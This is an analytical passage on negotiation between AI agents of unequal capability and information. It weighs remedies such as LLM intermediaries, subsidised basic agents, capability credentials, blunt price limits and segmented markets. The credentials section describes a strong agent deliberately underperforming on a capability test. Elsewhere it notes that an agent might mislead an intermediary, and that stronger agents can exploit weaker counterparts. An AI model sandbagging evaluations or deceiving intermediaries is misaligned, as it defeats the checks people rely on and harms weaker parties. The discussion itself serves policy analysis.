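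*Information design* means choosing who learns what, and in how much detail. A marketplace might tell two agents that a profitable deal exists without revealing either side's limit. The right level of detail depends on the model. In the two-resource markets, GPT-6 Sol did better with rankings than with exact values (97.7% of the possible gains versus 90.8%), while Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values (85.6% versus 72.1%). Hammond and colleagues note that the best design can be too hard to compute even in simple cases with several agents, and that more work is needed on designs that still work when agents reason imperfectly.

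Sellers may also disclose voluntarily, through a process economists call *unravelling*. The owner of the best used car proves its quality to get a better price. Buyers then assume that the remaining cars are worse, so the owner of the next-best car does the same, and eventually only owners of the worst cars stay silent. This works only if buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad car. If a weak buyer assumes that an undocumented car is average, every owner of a below-average car has a reason to say nothing.

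Hammond and colleagues also discuss *conditional revelation*, which DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed in 2023. An agent reveals a private fact only with a guarantee that doing so won't leave it worse off. In theory this allows efficient deals that secrecy would prevent, and it may suit AI agents because others can inspect their code. But a weak agent may be unable to check the guarantee if it is too complex for the agent to follow.

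Inspections and warranties require less reasoning, but neither helps a weak negotiator judge whether the price is good, and a stronger seller can write warranty exclusions that the buyer doesn't understand. A mechanic who inspects a car and also advises on the price gives the buyer added capability as well as information, but the buyer must trust the advice.

### An intermediary for both sides

A trusted intermediary can help with both gaps. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested one in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, an experiment in which 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised contract. The revision replaced the original only if both sides accepted it, which happened 87% of the time. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the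 final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who kept their original deals.

Private facts are safer to reveal once the price is settled. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to charge more. After that, she can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer. The intermediary also works out terms that suit both sides, which many negotiators struggle to do even when they have all the facts.

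But the proposals rarely changed the price. A seller who has talked a weaker buyer into a bad price can reject any revision that lowers it, so this method can increase the gains from a deal without dividing them more fairly. Yang and Nyarko also studied people, and an AI agent might be better at misleading the intermediary to get favourable terms.

### Giving the weaker side a better agent

A capability gap also has an obvious remedy, a better agent. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who cannot afford one. He compares this to the public defenders that US courts provide for defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer. People could also receive vouchers or computing credits and choose their own provider. Krier expects the cost to fall towards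 zero as the technology becomes cheaper.

Sharp and colleagues consider a similar idea, called "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They warn that relying on one provider could lock a government in and weaken competition, which might increase inequality. They leave open whether a public agent would work better than subsidies for private ones.

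A basic agent would prevent the worst mistakes, such as the money-losing contracts that the weakest models accept. An automatic profit check, which Liang and Xu recommend for weak models, can also prevent these. But it would approve the restaurant chain's $15 deals, because they are profitable. Exploitation depends on the difference between the two agents, so a basic agent that improves every year still falls behind if the other side's agent improves faster. Krier would concentrate subsidies on important matters such as healthcare and legal representation, and leave out minor ones such as parking disputes. That keeps the cost down but offers little protection against a disadvantage that builds up over many small dealings.

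### Matching agents of similar ability

Another approach is to keep unequal agents apart. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, suggest giving agents credentials that state their main capabilities, the tools they can use and who is responsible for them. Transactions would pass through independent clearinghouses, and owners could tell their agents to deal only with agents of the same capability level. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, mention basic agents and matching agents by capability as possible remedies, but doubt that the problem will be easy to solve.

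Matching agents by capability reduces the choice of trading partners. If every large wholesaler uses a strong agent, a restaurant chain with a weak one may have nobody to buy from. Matching also doesn't close information gaps, since two equally capable agents can still have different information.

The credentials also have to be accurate, but a strong agent can deliberately do badly on a test. If half of all agents are strong, and the test labels 90% of the ordinary agents and 30% of the strong ones as ordinary, a quarter of the agents with that label are strong. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) uses the same calculation for consumers who see an imperfect signal of an AI product's quality. If agents don't have to follow the matching rule, even accurate credentials could backfire by showing strong agents which opponents are easiest to exploit.

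### Simple rules and separate markets

Brunnermeier proposes several ways for central banks and financial regulators to protect themselves when they cannot understand the AI agents they deal with. He presents them as speculative preparations for a bad scenario and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

One proposal is to replace finely tuned rules with strict, blunt ones, because every detail in a rule gives a more capable agent something to exploit. The proposal draws on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do and wants to guard against the worst case. Under the model's assumptions, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output.

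The restaurant chain could apply the same idea by programming its agent never to pay more than $460. Every completed order would then bring the chain at least $40, however persuasive the wholesaler's agent was. The software has to enforce the limit, since *Emergent Risks* reports that instructing agents to behave fairly often doesn't stop exploitation. A simple rule also blocks some good deals. If an order cost the wholesaler $470, the limit would prevent a sale that could have benefited both sides. Brunnermeier acknowledges that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike, and calls this a retreat.

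He also recommends segmented markets, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue malfunctioned, people could keep trading in the other one, so regulators could shut down AI trading more safely. In a single market, a sudden shutdown would remove most of the available buyers and sellers and leave traders exposed to risks they thought they had covered. A human venue would also preserve human trading skills. But each venue would have fewer participants in normal times, which would make trading harder and spread risk less widely.

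Keeping AI agents out of the human venue might be difficult, because agents can now avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. It could also conflict with Pattison and colleagues' principle that people should normally be able to send an agent anywhere they could go themselves. They allow exceptions for spaces meant for humans when these have a concrete justification, and a fallback for financial crises might qualify.

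Requiring a person to approve large transactions helps against a capability gap only if that person understands the transactions. Brunnermeier points out that someone who doesn't understand a transaction will approve it blindly, and that people who have to approve too many stop checking them. In both cases, the requirement makes a person liable for transactions they don't control.

### Secrecy that a stronger agent can see through

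Central banks have sometimes been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a failing bank, so that banks don't count on help and take extra risks. Brunnermeier thinks this "constructive ambiguity" will stop working, because AI agents can infer the hidden rule from a central bank's past behaviour. Only people who cannot infer the rule would still find the central bank's decisions arbitrary.

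A company's negotiating agent could have the same problem. If it always makes a concession after the third refusal, a stronger agent that has dealt with it many times will learn to refuse three times. Keeping the rule secret protects the company only until the other agent learns it.

Publishing the rule is only a partial solution, because being predictable also helps an opponent. Brunnermeier concludes that the only reliable form of ambiguity is genuine randomness within publicly announced limits. For example, the company's agent could decide at random whether to concede after the second, third, fourth or fifth refusal. Even an opponent that knew this rule couldn't predict the outcome of any one negotiation. But the agent will sometimes hold out when conceding would have been better, just as a central bank that acted at random might refuse to rescue a bank it should have saved.

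### Objections to measuring capability separately

Capability has many dimensions and no single scale, which is one objection to giving it its own place in a risk assessment. The procedure doesn't need a single scale, because it compares two particular agents on a particular task and gives the result in dollars. But the result applies only to that task, so an assessor who finds that a model loses $15 per order of cooking oil has learned little about how it would negotiate a lease.

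A related objection is that a model's rank in general tests is a poor guide to how it will bargain against models from other companies. Even when Liang and Xu's models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. This is another good reason to test the actual models rather than estimate risk from rankings.

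Replacing one company's model with another's changes the model's habits as well as its ability, so the assessor should report the result as the effect of switching models, not of capability. Comparing a larger and a smaller model from the same company, or giving the same model more or less time to reason, comes closer to isolating ability. The distinction may not matter to a company that only wants to know how much it will lose, since switching models changes both habits and ability.

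The last objection is that a separate entry for capability could count the same harm twice. Hammond and colleagues already say that their risk factors overlap, and the invented example shows how this could happen. Equalising the facts would save the chain $20, and equalising the models would save it $25. The chain loses only $35, but an assessor who entered these figures under separate headings would report a loss of $45, because the $10 interaction would be counted under both.

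Giving the interaction its own entry avoids double counting. The entries are then $10 for information asymmetry, $15 for capability asymmetry and $10 for the interaction. Leaving capability out would also avoid double counting, but it would hide the $15 loss that remains after full disclosure. If the assessor can't run all four versions, it is safer to report the total loss once and name both possible causes.
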